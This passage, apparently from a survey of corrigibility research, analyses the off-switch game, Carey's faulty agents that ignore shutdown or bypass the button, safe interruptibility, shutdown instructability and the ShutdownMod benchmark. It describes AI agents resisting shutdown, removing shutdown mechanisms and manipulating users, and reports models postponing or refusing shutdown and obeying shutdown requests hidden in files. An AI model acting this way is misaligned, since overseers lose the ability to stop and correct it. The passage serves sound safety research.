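If the robot always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the robot sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational human who shares its goal. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less often. Always deferring doesn't worsen the pair's results if the human knows everything the robot knows, but this is least likely with a very capable robot.

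*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons for doubt. An AI might not value learning, in which case the information in the human's decision gives it no reason to wait. Even if it does, it might not learn people's actual preferences.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot in the first example could disable its switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide. That would be worth 5, while waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 4. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore counts the lack of other sources of information as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

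### Carey's faulty agents

All these results assume that the robot's model of its own uncertainty is correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when programmers get it wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's reward function while trying to maximize it.

In the example above, a wrong prior can make the robot act without waiting for the human. Suppose the action is good only half the time, but the programmers have made the robot certain that it is good. If the human is wrong 1% of the time, the robot values waiting at 9.9 and acting at 10, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 0 on average, and waiting is worth 4.9.

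Carey mainly considers an error in the reward function. The human recommends actions, and the agent decides whether to follow the recommendations. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

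The faulty agent is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the human. But it prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so nothing the human recommends can change its choice. In 5% of all cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever they recommend.

A shutdown command does not help, even if the human can give it after the agent has started on the risky path and before the damage is done. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty agent expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the command and violates D1. Soares and colleagues earlier made the same point in general terms with their example of an agent that drugs people.

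Carey then hard-codes the agent to obey. The human can now recommend the safe action and, if the agent takes the risky path anyway, tell it to stop. A sound agent earns 1 and a faulty one is stopped and earns 0, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works only if the agent has to pass through a state where the human can give the command. If the faulty agent can avoid such a state, it does, which violates D2, and the human again expects to lose.

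A large reward for shutting down keeps the faulty agent on the path with the button. But the sound agent also shuts down to get the reward, so the human gets 0 in every case.

### Indifference in the same setting

Carey also tests a simple form of utility indifference, which gives the agent the same utility for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing once it had reached the button. If going around the button is slightly worse for the faulty agent, it goes to the button and obeys, and the average is again 0.9. If going around is slightly better, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's parts, it does so and the human expects to lose. As in the earlier copper wiring example, the outcome depends on the sign of a trivial difference. Carey notes that the detour can also represent an agent removing its own shutdown mechanism, so the same example violates D4.

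Giving the agent the utility it would have received by avoiding shutdown altogether does not solve this either, because the agent is then exactly indifferent and its choice is undefined. If it breaks ties by deferring to the human, it defers whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and there is little point in having an autonomous agent.

Carey calls this version of indifference very naive, and a sign error is a drastic mistake. The examples show that such failures are possible but don't show how often they would occur. Defenders of the off-switch game could reply that the agent should also be uncertain about its reward formula. Carey answers that it would need to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that no real system can reason over all possible worlds and values. Programmers would have to use approximations, which could contain the same errors the button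 is meant to catch.

A check on the agent's model can fail for the same reason. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that an agent obey for a trial period and continue if its model predicts the human's recommendations poorly. Carey imagines an agent that cannot tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. It sees the human choose what looks like the same action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and stops deferring. If the better action was shutting down, the agent ignores the command from then on.

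Carey would therefore put the shutdown command in a small, separate module whose code people can verify. The module could override the rest of the system even when the prior or the reward function is badly wrong. The agent must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and should have some small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework but does not construct one.

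## Do the five desiderata leave out something that matters?

The five desiderata do not require that the people at the button know enough to press it at the right time, and they do not limit the harm that stopping the agent may cause. An agent can obey every shutdown command, have no incentive to influence the button, and still leave its users worse off. Carey and Everitt add conditions that exclude such agents. Others have proposed a narrower requirement for agents that are still learning, or a single goal to replace the list.

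### Interruptions during learning

Carey's separate module would override the rest of the agent. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied how such overrides affect what an agent learns from rewards. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers gave the outdoor job the higher reward.

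Orseau and Armstrong's "safe interruptibility" requires only that interruptions not distort learning in this way. However often people have interrupted the agent, it should learn to act as if they will never do so again, so that it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to groups of agents and distinguishes it from plain interruptibility. People can make any agent interruptible by overriding its actions, but the overrides may change what it learns.

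Whether they do depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is the discount factor. In Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in s′, whatever the agent does next, while in Sarsa it is the action the agent takes next, even if an override forced it.

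The paper gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It can also visit the second state and earn 1 per step, which would be worth 2 without interruptions. But in the second state, people interrupt the agent at least half the time and force it to take an action that earns 0, so this plan yields less than 1.75. Sarsa learns the lower value and keeps the agent in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning calculates values as if the best action always follows, so it still learns a value of 2 for the second plan.

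Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to update the table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy when an override forces an action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa are safely interruptible in finite environments if the agent can reach every state and keeps exploring. They prove a similar result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), which announced the work, called it "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility.

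The result does not cover every learning method. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes makes them so. PPO and A2C, used to train the coin-collecting agents in the POST experiments, are policy-gradient methods.

The proofs also require the agent to ignore some stop signals, because constant interruptions could keep it from exploring parts of its environment. The share it ignores must eventually fall to zero, but it may fall slowly. Under one schedule in the paper, the agent ignores a signal with probability c/log(t) after t steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. If c is 1, the agent ignores about 7% of signals after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share but also lets the agent explore less. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the share could fall faster.

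### How interruptibility compares with the 2015 list

Orseau and Armstrong assume the designers chose the right reward function and worry that people's interventions will distort what the agent learns from it. Soares and colleagues, by contrast, want a button because U_N may be wrong. Interruptibility also meets D1 by force, except when a signal is ignored, so the agent doesn't need a reason to obey.

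In the coin case, a Q-learning agent has no reason to build the arm. When the arm presses the button after tails, an override takes control, but the update still uses the best action available after tails, which is worth 0, so building the arm is worth no more than watching the coin. This is the dead-button calculation (D5*), and it has the same weakness. The guarantee covers the override but not anything else people do when they interrupt. If people scrap stock whenever they press the button, the agent learns that losses follow presses and may learn to prevent presses.

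Safe interruptibility does not cover D4, because its definition concerns only the agent's own actions. On the building site, the override stops the agent but not the machinery that runs on its software. The agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it sees no benefit in the halting routine and builds machinery without it to gain 1 unit.

Orseau and Armstrong recognize a related gap. If people interrupt a robot every night at 2 a.m., it should prepare its work so that the pause does little damage, which they say may require a completely different solution.

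### Conditions that include the user

Carey and Everitt take as their example a chatbot trained to maximize the time that a person spends talking to it. Some users benefit from the conversation and others do not. The chatbot can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and it can also disobey by opening a new chat window. Their model gives the person a utility function, which the 2015 model does not, and sets 0 as the neutral level. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

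- Obedience: if the person asks for shutdown, the agent and any subagents are certain to shut down.
- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever the information they have implies that stopping the agent would be better for them than letting it continue. The agent must ensure that this always holds.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would give the person an expected utility of at least 0.

The main guarantee is that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the person an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. On average, the person therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always stopped, and caution means that always stopping has an expected utility of at least 0.

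Caution is needed because an agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose a system takes over a town's water pumps, and stopping it would then have a utility of −50, while letting it run would have a utility of −5. A vigilant operator lets it run. The system never disobeys anyone, but the town is worse off than at the neutral level.

### A chatbot that obeys and still does harm

The vigilance condition excludes a kind of harm that D1, D2 and D3 allow. Suppose the chatbot has 100 users. Fifty get a utility of 1 each from a long conversation, and the other fifty get −4 each, or 0 if they stop early. If the chatbot talks plainly, everyone in the second group notices the problem and asks it to stop, so the average utility is 50/100 = 0.5.

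Suppose a flattering style makes every conversation slightly longer but keeps 20 people in the second group from noticing that they should stop. The average falls to (50 − 20 × 4)/100 = −0.3, and the users would have been better off with no chatbot.

This chatbot meets D1 because it stops as soon as anyone asks. It flatters users to prolong conversations and would do so even if nobody could stop it, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause a request to stop, and it also meets D2 and D3. In Carey and Everitt's formal version of this case, the user's average utility is −0.25. Both the 2015 agent and a causally indifferent agent manipulate the user because doing so increases the task reward.

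Carey and Everitt define their conditions by what the agent does and what follows from it, whereas the 2015 desiderata concern the agent's incentives. This makes their conditions easier to test without knowing how the agent reasons. Whether an agent meets them also depends on the user. The same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a distracted one.

Carey and Everitt's definition is weaker than the 2015 list in other respects. It counts people as vigilant even if they ask for shutdown more often than necessary, so an agent that frightens people into stopping it can satisfy the definition, although D3 forbids this. An agent that does no work and shuts down harmlessly every time also satisfies it, which D5 was meant to prevent. The definition also permits some manipulation. In one of their examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating a person into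 giving it more computing power.

### Why obedience, if the agent knows best?

An agent could also protect its user by deciding for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it always shuts down when the user should want it to, whether or not the user asks. If such an agent is also cautious, it gives the same guarantee that the user's expected utility is at least 0.

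One chatbot in the example meets this definition by manipulating its users, working out what they really want, and then doing the opposite of what they say. This works until a user's values change and they want the chatbot to obey. The user's utility is then −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down.

Obedience and vigilance together protect people against changes in their values and behaviour. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent has both properties exactly when it does at least as well as shutting down would under every such change that leaves the person equally vigilant. TurnTrout had suggested that this protection is the underlying reason to want corrigible agents.

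Such an agent is hard to build. Carey and Everitt propose one that maximizes its task reward subject to the three conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the person's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could tell the agent to maximize it and would need a shutdown button much less. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the person, or penalties for large and irreversible effects. These may make people more vigilant, but the theorem requires that people never fail to ask for a shutdown they need. Even an unlikely lapse can outweigh all the benefits if the harm is large enough.

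### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would replace the list with a single goal, which is for the agent to be corrigible to a particular person or group, its "principal". He defines a corrigible agent as one that reliably acts to give its principal the power to fix flaws in its structure, thoughts and actions, including the consequences of those actions. The agent must leave the principal free to make their own choices, and it should avoid creating problems that the principal did not foresee.

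This definition revises a looser one, in which the agent also reflected on itself as a flawed tool. Harms removed that phrase because it put too much weight on how the agent reasons. He added "freely" to exclude an agent that secretly controls the person who is supposed to correct it.

The agent has no U_N, so D5 no longer applies. It makes paperclips only if its principal tells it to, and only to serve the principal. The conflict between D4 and D5 also disappears. In the machinery case, unstoppable machinery would take away the principal's power to correct what the agent has built, and the agent has no separate goal that the extra unit would advance.

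Harms takes this approach because he thinks the parts of corrigibility depend on each other. People control a shutdown only if they know what is happening and the controls still work, so the agent must keep them informed and look after the controls. It must also let them repair faults in its reasoning that could stop it from doing either. Harms regards the 2015 paper as a misstep because it tried to secure shutdown separately from the other parts. He points out that an agent indifferent to its shutdown button might still kill everyone, since people can interfere with its plans in other ways.

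In his sketch of a solution to the three-step problem, the agent scores points for following commands but ranks not manipulating the principal higher. It usually prefers to stay on, because it can protect and serve the principal better while running, so it has a reason to prevent the button press. The approach relies solely on the agent's stronger aversion to manipulation to stop it. An agent with a gap in its concept of manipulation could use that gap to stay on, which would violate D2.

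Harms accepts that manipulation is hard to define. An agent can mislead people using only true statements, or by directing their attention away from something important. It is also unclear whether an agent manipulates people when it gives them relevant facts and can predict exactly what they will decide. Harms does not present the score as a finished measure of corrigibility, and he would rather point an agent towards a simple, natural concept than train it on a formula. His proposal is therefore open to Thornley's worry that trained aversions may cover only the methods that trainers thought to penalize.

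The question of how much effort to put into staying stoppable also comes up again, since an agent that cares only about its principal's power to correct it could go on inspecting its machinery forever. The principal can at least tell this agent that the machinery is safe enough, but the result then depends on the principal's judgment, as does the agent's conduct in general. Carey and Everitt warn that users of any controllable system may make harmful requests, and that designers may have to limit users' control in such cases.

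### Testing language models with ShutdownMod

Most of these requirements are difficult to measure, but researchers can test whether a model stops when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests. They cut each recording at some point, inserted a shutdown request, and noted how a model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. They counted postponing, refusing or trying to continue the task as non-compliance.

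The recordings came from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The plan was to give each of seven models six kinds of request at ten points in each of 50 recordings per source, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests ranged from a plain order to stop to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

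Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without signatures, with 300 responses per model on each set of programming tasks. In another test, they hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. The agent should ignore these requests because they do not come from an operator.

| Model | Non-compliant, SWE-bench | Non-compliant, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliant, SWE-chat | Non-compliant, Terminal-Bench without signatures | Stopped for a hidden request |
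|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

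The low non-compliance rates in the main test do not count every response in which a model failed to stop. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek stopped in 71.5% of its responses and Qwen in 73.9%. In another 20.0% and 14.4% respectively, the models neither stopped nor counted as non-compliant, for example because the reply was empty or malformed. Some of the counted failures were mild. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses whose reasons the researchers could label, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

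Other failures were clearer. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. Kimi postponed one confirmed shutdown and gave as its reason that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for not complying was that the request looked suspicious, but few of the models that gave it checked the signature. These reasons come from what the models wrote and may not be what caused their behaviour.

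The hidden requests expose another gap in the 2015 list. D1 requires the agent to shut down when told but does not specify who may give the order. In the three-step model, Press is a set of observations, so a convincing forgery counts as a press. Without signatures, Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones. Qwen stopped for none of the hidden requests but failed to comply with almost half of the genuine ones on Terminal-Bench. With only 32 hidden requests per model, small differences between models could easily be due to chance, but a gap this large probably isn't.

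Models may also behave better if they recognize a test. Two other language models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably a better guide to ordinary behaviour, although they cover only programming.

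ShutdownMod measures only D1 of the five desiderata. Biyani and colleagues note that a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would appear fully compliant, so the test does not cover D2. The models also had no opportunity to provoke a request (D3) or to build a subagent that might ignore one (D4). The hidden requests are slightly relevant to D5, since an agent that stops for a forged order fails to do its job. The Palisade experiments come closer to testing D2, because they let models tamper with the shutdown mechanism. ShutdownMod also does not test vigilance, because the request arrives whatever the agent has told its user.
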